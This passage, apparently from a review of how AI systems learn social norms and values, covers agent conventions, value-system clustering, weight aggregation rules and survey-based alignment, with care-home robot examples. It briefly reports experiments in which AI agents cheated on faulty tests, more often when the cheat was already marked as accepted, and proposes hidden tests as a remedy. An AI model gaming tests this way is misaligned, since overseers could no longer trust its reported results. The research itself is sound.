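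As the population grows, its choice of convention becomes more predictable. In a follow-up with pairs of words, simulated populations above a certain size settled on the same word every time, because their interactions amplified small biases from the models' training. The critical size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A newcomer to a population above that size would be learning the biases of a particular language model. Anagnou and Salge don't count a convention reached this way as a norm, because no other outcome is possible from the same starting conditions.

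Such groups don't always settle on useful norms either. In another experiment that Anagnou and Salge describe, agents could punish cheats and also punish those who failed to punish. When researchers told the agents to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and those who punished cheating were punished themselves. In those runs, a newcomer with perfect normative competence would have learned not to punish cheats.

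Agents given different backgrounds can still answer more alike than people from those backgrounds do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, had agents answer questions from the World Values Survey as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how far apart the answers were, the most common human answers in the five countries scored 44. When one model played all five people, the score was at most 36, and it fell further after the agents saw each other's answers. Checking each agent separately would not have revealed this, because how well agents matched their own countries was almost uncorrelated with how much they differed from one another.

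Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, found similar uniformity in AI agents' judgements of fairness. They repeated a well-known experiment in which groups agree on a rule for distributing income before the members know their own share. Groups of people and groups of AI agents both tended to prefer the rule that maximises total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the poorest. The AI groups chose it more uniformly, but their judgements varied with the model and the language used to describe each agent's persona.

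This uniformity weakens the evidence a newcomer gets from watching several agents. In the apple game, ten agents leaving other people's apples alone raised the probability of a norm from 0.05 to 0.97, but that calculation treats each agent as independent evidence. If the ten were copies of one model that always acted alike, they would count as a single observation, and the probability would rise only to about 0.09. Similarly, a robot that watched ten identical robots avoid a corridor would have good evidence about how that model of robot behaves but very little about the home's norms.

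People can still correct such a group, but more easily before it has accepted a practice. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. In a care home, a carer's objection would have to reach the robots' shared records before the robots treat a practice as settled, and someone would have to be able to remove the practice from the records later.

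The robot also needs to record whether a person or a machine objected. If only the delivery robots react when someone pushes a trolley on the right, keeping left may be only the robots' convention. The manager can find out by switching the delivery robots off for a week, an option that Anagnou and Salge's tests don't offer for people. If the carers still correct each other for keeping right, they uphold the norm themselves, though they may have learned it from the robots.

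## Finding several value systems in one society and combining them

Carers who uphold the same rules can still disagree about which of two conflicting values matters more. When a frail resident wants to walk to the garden alone, some will put her safety first and others her independence. A robot that learned one set of priorities for the whole home would be wrong about many people there. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that divides a society into groups with different priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends it to agents that act over many steps. Both methods group people by their stated preferences, whereas the soup study grouped its players by ethnicity beforehand.

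### One meaning, several sets of weights

Both papers assume that the members of a society roughly agree on what each value means and differ in how much it matters to them. What a value means in a given setting is its grounding, a ranking of behaviours by how well they serve it. The researchers represent this ranking by giving every behaviour a number for each value. A member's value system is a set of weights that add up to 1, and their overall score for a behaviour is

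score = *w*₁ × (score on value 1) + *w*₂ × (score on value 2) + …

For behaviour that takes many steps, the score on a value is the sum of the rewards for each step. Each value therefore has its own reward function, which everyone shares, and only the weights differ between groups.

Suppose the robot can walk beside the resident, let her go alone or seat her by the window. A cautious group of carers gives safety a weight of 0.8 and independence 0.2, while a balanced group gives each 0.5.

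| Behaviour | Safety | Independence | Cautious group's total | Balanced group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk beside her | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Let her go alone | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Seat her by the window | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The cautious group likes the window best and the walk alone least. The balanced group prefers that the robot walk beside her, and likes the window least.

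Coherence measures how well the shared grounding matches members' views on one value at a time. Suppose three of ten carers think walking beside her is safer than leaving her to sit. Those three agree with the table on two of the three pairs of behaviours, and the other seven agree on all three, so coherence for safety is (7 + 3 × 2/3) / 10, or 0.9.

Representativeness is the same calculation for overall preferences: the share of a member's comparisons that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over all members. Suppose six of ten carers rank the behaviours exactly as the cautious group does, and three rank them exactly as the balanced group does. The tenth carer likes letting the resident go alone most and the window least. The balanced group's weights correctly predict two of this carer's three comparisons, so representativeness is (9 + 2/3) / 10, or 0.97.

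Conciseness is the share of pairs that the two most similar groups rank differently. The two groups here agree only that walking beside her is better than letting her go alone, so conciseness is 0.67. If the tenth carer were put in a separate group, representativeness would rise to 1, but conciseness would fall to 0.33 because the new group would differ from the balanced one on only one pair. A description with one group per person would fit everyone but would not summarise their values.

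The two papers balance these aims differently. The 2025 paper chooses the grouping with the highest ratio of conciseness to (1 − representativeness). The 2026 paper minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which puts more emphasis on fitting the members. Both maximise the coherence of the grounding before optimising these ratios.

### From comparisons to policies

The method starts with pairs of recorded behaviours. For each pair, members say which behaviour they prefer overall and which does better on each value, or that they see no difference. The method uses comparisons rather than watching people because people mostly do what they think best, and rewards learned from those choices may misjudge other behaviours. It treats the answers as noisy in the same way as the carers' choices in the tea-trolley example.

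The algorithm begins with arbitrary scores and weights for a limited number of groups. It assigns each member to the group whose weights best predict that member's overall preferences, adjusts the scores and weights to reduce the remaining errors, then assigns everyone again. Whenever coherence drops below the best level so far, the algorithm raises the penalty for contradicting members' answers about single values, to keep it from improving its predictions by changing what a value such as "safety" means.

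This cycle can get stuck on a poor grouping, so the algorithm keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes makes a random change to one, such as adding or removing a group. In the 2026 version, the algorithm also moves the members of a smaller group into a larger one if the two groups' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

The 2026 version also learns how to act. A single neural network chooses an action based on the current situation and a set of weights, so each group's weights produce a separate policy. While the network trains, members compare examples of what it has just done. This step proved essential. The earlier method, which lacks it, predicted 91.5% of preferences in a simulated firefighting task, but agents that acted on its rewards were incompetent.

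### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The tests of the 2026 method used programs, not people, as members. The researchers had chosen each program's weights, and all the programs used the same grounding.

In the first test, a firefighter in a burning building has to put out the fire and rescue people. The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. The researchers created a society of 15 members, three for each of five value systems. In the second test, a car crosses a grid of roads, and the three values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). This society had 28 members, two for each of 14 value systems.

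The researchers ran each test ten times and measured the results on comparisons held back from training. The best alternative was PbMORL, an earlier method that learns the rewards but doesn't look for groups, so the researchers had to add a grouping step.

| | Firefighters | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| True value systems | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
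| Best rival's representativeness | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Coherence, by value | 0.951 to 0.967 | 0.748 to 0.886 |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.044 |

The firefighter result is good, although the method found all five groups in only two of the ten runs. The driving result shows that a method can score high on representativeness without identifying a society's real groups. The method predicted 91% of members' preferences while merging 14 value systems into about five. It could do this because many of the 14 led to similar choices.

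The groups the method found were also similar. In the driving test, the two most similar groups ranked only 4.4% of pairs differently, while the method mispredicted 9.2% of members' preferences. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from the method's errors. In some runs, two groups with different weights led to the same policy. The grounding was also hard to learn. The method got about a quarter of the comparisons on comfort wrong, even though all the members agreed on what comfort meant.

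Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that their method demands less of people than PbMORL, because members answer questions only about their own priorities and not about arbitrary weights. But it still requires a great many answers. With the published settings for the firefighter test, 11 of the 15 members judge 300 new pairs in each of 400 rounds. That is about 88,000 pairs per member, with three questions about each pair. At ten seconds per question, a person would need about a month of answering nonstop. They acknowledge that the method would have to use far fewer questions in real applications.

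### Train travellers in Switzerland

The 2025 paper uses human data from an earlier survey, in which 388 Swiss travellers each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that travellers cared about saving time, saving money and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. If a route was better on only one of these, they let the algorithm determine which route was more comfortable.

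The method predicted 80.7% of choices when it used a single value system for everyone, and it put almost all the weight on comfort. Using three value systems raised the accuracy to 84.5%.

| Group | Average size | Main weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

Some independent evidence suggests that these groups are real. The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, but 23% of the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. The cost group contained twice the usual share of shoppers, and its members had lower incomes and were less likely to have a car. The groups may therefore reflect circumstances more than lasting values. Someone who pays for a fast train to a meeting may take a cheaper one to go shopping, and the survey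 recorded only one purpose per person.

Part of the improvement from one group to three could be luck, because the study seems to measure fit on the same choices it used to assign people to groups. Someone who chose at random would match any single value system on about half of their nine choices. If an algorithm assigned them to whichever of three unrelated value systems fitted those choices best, the average match would rise to about 64%.

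The researchers also partly decided the number of groups. The algorithm always used as many groups as they allowed, up to 12. Their own ratio favoured two groups, but they chose three because two groups predicted barely better than one group (81.5%).

When the researchers dropped the values and trained one unrestricted reward function on everybody's choices, it predicted 96.4% of them. This raises the more basic possibility that the travellers had much the same preferences, and that three groups were needed only because a weighted sum of three simple values was too crude to describe them. For example, everyone might accept a slower train to save money until the delay reached half an hour. The unrestricted function may also have partly memorised the answers, since each traveller compared different trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than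 their model allows, and accept some loss of accuracy so that they can explain choices in terms of values.

### Merging several value systems into one

Separate value systems are useful when the robot can treat people differently. For example, it could follow a resident's own priorities when she wants to go for a walk. But the residents share one television in the common room and one lock on the garden door, so some decisions need a single set of weights.

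Suppose five members weight independence at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and each gives the remaining weight to safety. The merged weight depends on what the merging rule minimises.

| What the rule minimises | Merged weight | Total distance from members | Largest distance from any member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Total squared distance | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Largest distance | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

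The three results are the median, the mean and the midpoint between the two extremes. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, treat them as cases of one formula, called ℓp-regression. The merged weight *w* is the one that minimises

(|*w* − *w*₁|ᵖ + |*w* − *w*₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/*p*)

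where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the members' weights. Setting *p* to 1 gives the median and setting it to 2 gives the mean. As *p* grows, large distances count for more and more, until only the largest one matters. A designer can also give some members more influence than others, but this has no effect when *p* is infinite.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the case *p* = 1 utilitarian, because it serves the group's total welfare, and the case *p* = ∞ egalitarian, because it favours whoever is worst off. These names assume that a gap of 0.1 between the merged weight and a member's own weight is equally bad for everyone. That may not be true if one member is a resident who can't go outside and another is a carer who would only have to fetch her coat.

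Merging members' weights may not produce a compromise between their decisions. Suppose a walk to the garden would increase independence by 3 points and reduce safety by 2. Someone who gives independence a weight of *w* will allow the walk if 3*w* > 2(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.4. Four of the five members would refuse. A robot using the merged weights of 0.20 or 0.34 would also refuse, but one using 0.50 would allow the walk against the wishes of those four members. For a shorter walk that reduces safety by only 1 point, *w* must be above 0.25. Three members would still refuse, but a robot using the mean of 0.34 would allow it.

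With two values and an odd number of members, the median always gives the decision that most members would make. With more values it may not, because it merges each weight separately. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) therefore proposes choosing the merged value system whose decisions differ least from those of the individual members. This goal, called minimal decision divergence, seems better than closeness between weights, because the decisions affect people directly. But it requires a list of decisions to compare, and nobody had built such a method when the paper proposed it.

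The rules also differ in how much they reward exaggeration. If the member at 0.9 claimed to be at 1.0, the median wouldn't change, the mean would rise from 0.34 to 0.36, and the midpoint would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. If members knew the home used the midpoint, those at both ends would have a reason to overstate their views.

### Agreements that people can refuse

A member at 0.9 may not want to join an agreement at 0.2 or even 0.5. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets people refuse such an agreement. Each person has a value system and two limits on how far they will move, one for the importance of values and one for what the values mean. A program represents each person and connects to other programs whose positions are within both people's limits. At each step, the program moves towards its neighbours' positions,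 with some pull back towards its original position, and drops any neighbour no longer within the limits. Eventually everyone who is still connected settles on a common value system.

If the five members each accepted a difference of at most 0.25, the four lower ones would form a group and the fifth would stay alone. The four would agree on about 0.15, which is below their median and mean of 0.2. This is because the method assumes that people mind more about changes to values they rank highly, so it divides each change by 1 minus the person's own weight for that value before squaring it. The member at 0.1 gives safety a weight of 0.9, so the same change counts almost four times as much for that member as for a member at 0.2.

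The weights measure only how someone divides their concern between the values, not how much they care overall. They therefore can't identify people with strong commitments, though it seems reasonable to give such people more say. A carer who always chooses safety but gives little thought to either value would have as much influence as one who lies awake worrying about falls.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that consulted its residents about energy policy in 2020. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and gave written reasons. Other researchers had used these answers to estimate how 876 participants ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination, and which values each person considered relevant to each policy.

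Nobody had asked the participants how far they were willing to compromise, so the researchers tried four limits on compromise, based on how far apart the participants were. The strictest limit produced 45 groups, including one large group and many of a single person, while looser limits produced 8, 3 and 1. With survey data from 36 European countries, strict, medium and loose limits produced 11, 2 and 1 groups, respectively.

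The researchers prefer the version with eight groups, and its results show differences between groups that a single average can hide. Becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands was the least popular policy overall, averaging 4.7 points out of 100. But it came first in the rankings calculated from two groups' shared values, and last in the ranking calculated from another's.

The paper reports that smaller groups left participants better off than a single ℓp agreement did. This is partly true by definition, since a person alone in a group gets exactly what they want on this measure. The comparison also scores every method by the quantity that the new method was built to maximise. The egalitarian version of ℓp-regression worked as intended on the question of which values were relevant, with a narrow gap between the best-off and worst-off participants, but most participants did better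 under the decentralised method.

### Whether people mean the same thing by a value

The methods of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues depend on people sharing a grounding, but neither study tests this. In the simulations, the researchers gave every member the same grounding. In the train study, they wrote the definitions themselves and generated the comparisons from them, so the perfect coherence of 1.000 shows only that the algorithm learned the researchers' definitions. Nobody asked the travellers what they meant by comfort. The 2025 paper suggests that the single value system may have put nearly all its weight on comfort because nothing constrained the algorithm's definition of comfort in 28% of cases. This may also partly explain the large comfort group. The paper also acknowledges that people in multicultural societies may not share a grounding.

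If people don't share a definition of a value, the method can record a difference in meaning as a difference in weight. Suppose most carers in a care home think sitting is safer than walking, because residents fall when they walk. The home's physiotherapists think walking is safer in the long run, because sitting weakens the legs. They give safety a weight of 0.8, so they encourage walks. A learner that uses the majority's definition of safety can fit this behaviour only by giving independence more than half the weight. It will then wrongly predict that the physiotherapists would side with a resident who refuses to wear her alarm.

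Such mistakes should lower coherence, since the physiotherapists, if asked, would say that walking is safer. But the drop may be too small to notice because coherence is averaged over all members. If 3% of a society ranked every pair of behaviours in the opposite order to everyone else on some value, coherence for that value could still reach 0.97. Coherence was no higher than 0.97 in the firefighter test, even though the members agreed completely. A designer would have to check coherence separately for each group to see the problem.

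The Dutch data offer some evidence about real people. Each of the 876 participants' estimated views consist of 30 yes-or-no entries, one for each combination of value and policy. The average distance that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report implies that two participants typically differed on about six of the 30. This difference is substantial, but participants may have disagreed more than the data show, because the estimates started from the same 30 entries for everybody and changed only where a person's choices or reasons conflicted with them. The entries also record only whether a value was relevant to a policy, and two people can agree that nature matters to a wind farm while disagreeing about whether the wind farm is good for nature.

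Merging people's different meanings of a value can produce a meaning that none of them holds. Abia and colleagues give the example of two people who both value security most. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. If gun ownership scores 1 on security for one and −1 for the other, the average is 0. The merged value system then ranks security first but treats gun ownership as irrelevant to it, which neither person would accept. Lera-Leri and colleagues, whose method merges meanings as well as weights, mention that people show respect at funerals by wearing black in Western cultures and white in Asian ones. A robot couldn't learn which color to wear from an average of the two.

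Abia and colleagues suggest leaving a value out of the merged system when people's definitions of it differ too much, but this would remove the values that people argue about most. They also suggest using a single definition for everyone when views are opposed, though somebody would then have to choose it. Their idea of splitting a value in two, for example into public and private security, looks more promising. The care home could ask separately about avoiding falls and avoiding physical decline. The physiotherapists' weights would then reflect what they care about, but everyone would have to answer more questions.

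Even people who agree on a ranking may not have comparable weights. Suppose someone gives safety and independence weights of 0.5 each, and a researcher then doubles all the safety scores. To predict the same choices, the weights must change to 1/3 for safety and 2/3 for independence. The towel example raised the same problem. Merging weights of 0.1 and 0.9 makes sense only if everyone's weights apply to the same scores.

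### What happens to a small minority

Suppose 97 members of a community give independence a weight of 0.2 and three give it 0.9. These are the results under each rule.

| Rule | Weight applied to the 97 | Weight applied to the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median (*p* = 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean (*p* = 2) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ℓp with *p* = 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Midpoint (*p* infinite) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Separate groups | 0.20 | 0.90 |

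The median ignores the minority, and would do so even if the minority had 49 members. The mean gives the minority a little influence, in proportion to its size. With the midpoint, three people count as much as the other 97, and a single person would have the same effect. Abia and colleagues think the egalitarian rule suits cases such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matters a great deal to a few people and hardly affects anyone else. They would use the median when views are fairly uniform, or when the organisers want to limit the influence of a small group that is trying to sabotage the process. But the median would ignore three wheelchair users just as it would ignore three saboteurs, so whoever sets *p* needs to know which kind of minority is involved.

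A clustering method may not give a minority its own group, even when that looks like the best outcome for the minority. Suppose a society has two large groups that rank 40% of pairs differently, and a minority of 3% that agrees with one of them on 90% of pairs. Everyone differs from their own group's ranking on 5% of pairs. If the minority has its own group, the average error is 0.05 and conciseness is 0.10, so the 2026 paper's score, where lower is better, is 0.05 / 1.10, or 0.045. If the minority joins the nearest large group, its own error rises to about 0.14, but the average error rises only to 0.053. Conciseness increases to 0.40, so the score is 0.053 / 1.40, or 0.038, and the method merges the minority into the larger group. The minority would have to make up more than 15% of the society to keep its own group. Under the ratio in the 2025 paper, it would be merged whatever its size.

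A minority that disagreed with both large groups on 45% of pairs would keep its own group under either score, even if it made up only 3% of the population. People who agree with their neighbours about nearly everything are at risk of being merged into a larger group, because the score counts every pair of behaviours equally. Their few differences may matter enormously to them, such as what they may eat or who may wash them. A designer could reduce this problem by asking members which comparisons matter most to them and giving those more weight.

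The algorithm doesn't always find the grouping with the best score. In the train study, it used every group it was allowed, so the researchers' limit determined whether the 38 travellers who cared about cost had a group. They had a group when the limit was three, but when only one group was allowed, the value system meant to represent them gave cost no weight. The simulated societies can't show how the 2026 method treats small minorities, because each of their value systems had the same number of members.

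The decentralised method protects a minority's views more reliably, since nobody has to join an agreement outside their limits. But when the home has to decide whether to lock the garden door, the three members at 0.9 are still outnumbered. Merging the two groups' weights by headcount still gives a median of 0.20, while counting each group once gives 0.55. Counting each group once also gives people a reason to split into several groups before the merge.

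## Asking people directly through surveys and public deliberation

The Dutch municipality that consulted its residents about energy policy asked them for their priorities rather than inferring them from how they heated their homes. Language model researchers often ask people directly too. Some use large surveys of what people consider right or important, while others ask people to propose and vote on rules for an AI. Asking can reveal values that people seldom show in their behavior, but it depends on people knowing what they value and being asked the right questions.

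### From measuring opinions to voting on rules

Researchers used surveys early on to check whose opinions a model already expressed. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys to a model made by Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions they weren't close to anyone's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of survey respondents in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it.

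Asking the model how a Russian would answer moved its answers towards Russian opinion overall, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians and the same share of Americans considered sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model assigned that answer a probability of under 1% by default and 74% when asked how a Russian would answer.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked the public for rules instead of opinions. Anthropic already trained its models to follow a "constitution", a written list of principles. For this experiment, it invited 1,002 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers had no data on race and screened out people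 who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. After moderation, 275 of the 1,127 statements remained.

The software then sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, the larger with just under two thirds of the people. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers kept statements scoring above about 0.72, which gave the public constitution as many ideas as Anthropic's own. A statement that 90% of each group agreed with would score 0.81 and be included. A statement that 98% of the larger group but only 60% of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.59 and be excluded, even though about 85% of all participants supported it.

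*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is fair for any minority too small to form its own group. If 3% of participants opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score above 0.9, even if all the opponents were in the smaller group.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and language. It explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer. On political questions, though, the public's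 model seemed to decline more often, and its answers were a slightly worse match for the opinions of Americans of every political leaning.

A model that followed rules chosen by Americans sounded a little less like Americans. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people with strong opinions may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics. A survey of people's own values can't measure that preference unless it includes a question about it.

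### Turning survey answers into training data

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, start from people's own values, using the Integrated Values Survey's interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the 41 of its 59 groups of questions that are about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They left out questions about factual beliefs, such as whether elections are fair, and personal habits, such as going to religious services.

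The first release of the dataset covers 20 countries, including India, Brazil, Japan, Russia and Sweden. Zimbabwe is the only African country, and no Arab country is included. The researchers drew 100 respondents from each country to match its mix of sex, age and education. For each respondent and question group, a language model read the person's answers and demographic details and wrote five "triplets", each containing a request for advice, a reply the respondent should prefer and a reply they should reject. That comes to 410,000 triplets, though the paper gives the total as about 500,000.

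In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against joining. Training on such examples makes a model more likely to give the preferred kind of reply.

The researchers trained a separate model for each of five countries and compared each model's advice with an older study that scored societies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much they reward individual performance. The average error fell by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India, from 1.30 points to 0.94). This is a good test in one respect, because the scores came from a different survey of different people, but those people were all middle managers.

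In a second test, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan chose which of two replies was more typical of their country. They picked the trained model's reply over the original model's about 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone (58%) could be due to chance. The researchers used the 36 questions on which the two models' scores differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

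The five national models were also much more alike than the five countries. On the nine dimensions, the average distance between two models was 18% of the average distance between two countries. Much of this loss seems to have happened in training, since the dataset preserved more of the differences. A simple program could tell from a respondent's triplets which of the five countries they came from 78% of the time.

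### One question answered in three ways

A model that gives every Indian user the most typical Indian advice represents India in one sense, but it misrepresents the many Indians whose views differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. The question about democracy and the economy shows how they differ.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does when asked which matters more | Main difficulty |
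|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the case for each answer that a reasonable person might give | Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Argues for the economy if told to take the view of someone who puts prosperity first | A label such as "Russian" can produce a stereotype |
| Distributional | Answers "a strong economy" 41% of the time to match the United States, or 83% to match Russia | Harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them |

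The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers acceptable. It suits a person who wants advice, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer this way. The third suits a researcher who wants to predict survey results. It would suit a care home poorly, because a robot that matched the split in carers' views on locking the garden door would lock it on some days and leave it open on others, at random.

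Training a model for accuracy works against matching the spread of answers in a population. Suppose 60% of a country gives one answer and 40% the other. A model that always gives the first answer will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that gives the two answers in the right proportions will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so training for accuracy favors the model that never gives the minority's answer.

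Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found this pattern in tests on 12 countries. Training a large model on survey answers raised its accuracy on new questions from 49.7% to 57.9%, but its answers had only half the spread of people's answers, measured by standard deviation. The share was 70% to 87% for Western countries and 11% for Nigeria. Making the model choose its answers more randomly barely helped. Always giving each country's most common answer to a question would have scored 63.2%, though the most common answers were identified from the same data used for scoring.

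A model can match a population's overall distribution of opinion and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that reverses the two groups' opinions will still match the overall figure of 50%.

### Whose values, in which situations, from what evidence

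*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset collected to examine the assumptions behind surveys. The researchers recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and checked each person's ties to the culture by nationality, language, family background and years of residence. Participants completed two standard values questionnaires. They then chose realistic dilemmas they thought would show what was distinctive about their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote the answer they considered right.

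The results cast doubt on treating each country as a single unit. The average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.31 on the researchers' scale, not much less than the 0.35 between cultures. Some of the 0.31 may be due to chance, because averages for small groups are less precise, and the gap between cultures might have been wider if the study had included a country such as Nigeria. But a robot in Singapore that used only the national average could be as wrong about an elderly Malay resident as if it had used figures from Japan. Profiles of individuals may work better than national labels. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) builds such profiles from individual respondents' answers and reports better predictions, particularly for countries whose values language models represent poorly.

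The questionnaires also predicted poorly what people would put first in a particular case. When a dilemma involved two values that a participant had ranked, the questionnaire predicted their order correctly about 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A language model sorted the participants' own terms into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any sorting errors would have pulled the figure towards 50%. Still, priorities did change with the subject. Conformity outranked self-direction in dilemmas about law and rights, and the order reversed for personal life choices. For example, a resident who puts independence first on a form may well want the robot to hold her arm on the stairs.

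This is a problem for PLURAL, which has a language model guess how a respondent's general views apply to a particular case. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. But nobody asked the respondents, and the one whose answers led to the advice about the strike might have wanted different advice for a worker in a dangerous factory. Showing a few hundred respondents the triplets written on their behalf would be a cheap way to find out.

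Another common source of data is people's choices between two replies from an AI. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for such choices in conversations meant to be about values or controversial subjects. Only 11% mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while over half mentioned helpfulness. The same answer can also reflect different values. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, the first to promote accuracy and the second to protect public order. They might disagree about whether a company should be held responsible for a true story that caused a panic.

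Asking people to rank their values avoids some of this guesswork. In 95% of cases, an AI judge found participants' answers consistent with the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, the figure fell only to 85%, so answers seem to reflect which values people chose more than the exact order.

### Stated values and conduct

Yao and colleagues call their evidence "revealed" values, but it comes from what participants wrote. Economists usually reserve the word for what people's choices imply, as in the soup study. People can state a value without acting on it, so a carer can rate residents' privacy as very important and still walk in without knocking.

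People's conduct doesn't always show what they value. The carer may be rushing because the home is short of staff, which the robot could find out by asking her. Asking is also the only option for situations that haven't happened yet. For example, in 2023 few people had done anything that showed how they wanted a chatbot to discuss the moon landing.

Comparing people's survey answers with their own behaviour would help. If a carer says that privacy matters and knocks on residents' doors whenever the shift is fully staffed, a care robot has good reason to believe her. If she never knocks, the robot should ask what she means by privacy.

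People's answers also depend on whether they are asked about themselves or their community. Yao and colleagues asked participants both questions, and the two sets of values differed. Agarwal and colleagues asked their evaluators what was typical of their country, and one Japanese evaluator remarked that society there emphasised harmony while they personally cared more about individual expression. Beliefs about the community are useful to an agent learning norms, but they may mislead an agent learning values, as the landlords' guesses about one another would have.

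### Who gets asked, and what

The survey behind PLURAL has nationally representative samples, but the people who checked the results were much less typical. Of the 68 Indian evaluators across the paper's two comparisons, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men. Getting representative answers is harder in a care home, where residents with advanced dementia can't fill in a questionnaire and a relative who answers for a resident may rank safety higher than the resident would.

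Translating survey questions and leaving them in English both cause problems. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become most similar to those of speakers of those languages. Agarwal and colleagues wrote all their triplets in English to separate differences of language from differences of value. That makes sense for an experiment, but it assumes that English can express what a respondent in Malaysia meant by obedience or respect. Wording also matters within a single language. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found that models from 2022 gave different answers about family or religion depending on whether the question used "important" or "unimportant".

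A survey also fixes its questions in advance. Collective Constitutional AI improved on this by letting participants write their own statements, but moderators still decided which were relevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't report anything. A robot that sees a carer steal from a resident could report it, so the public's view on this now matters. Collective Constitutional AI also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, which is often when a carer needs help.

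Survey answers go out of date. The interviews behind PLURAL took place between 2017 and 2022. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards their current values. If λ is 0.1 and the user changes their mind completely, the estimate has moved only about 41% of the way after five steps (1 − 0.9⁵). Meanwhile, the assistant's advice pulls the user back towards their old values. An AI model that learns from one survey and never updates has a λ of 0. In a simulation, this can hold a whole society to values that no longer suit its circumstances. The size of the effect among real people depends on how much assistants influence their users, and the model assumes a value for that influence.

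### Deliberation, in person or by proxy
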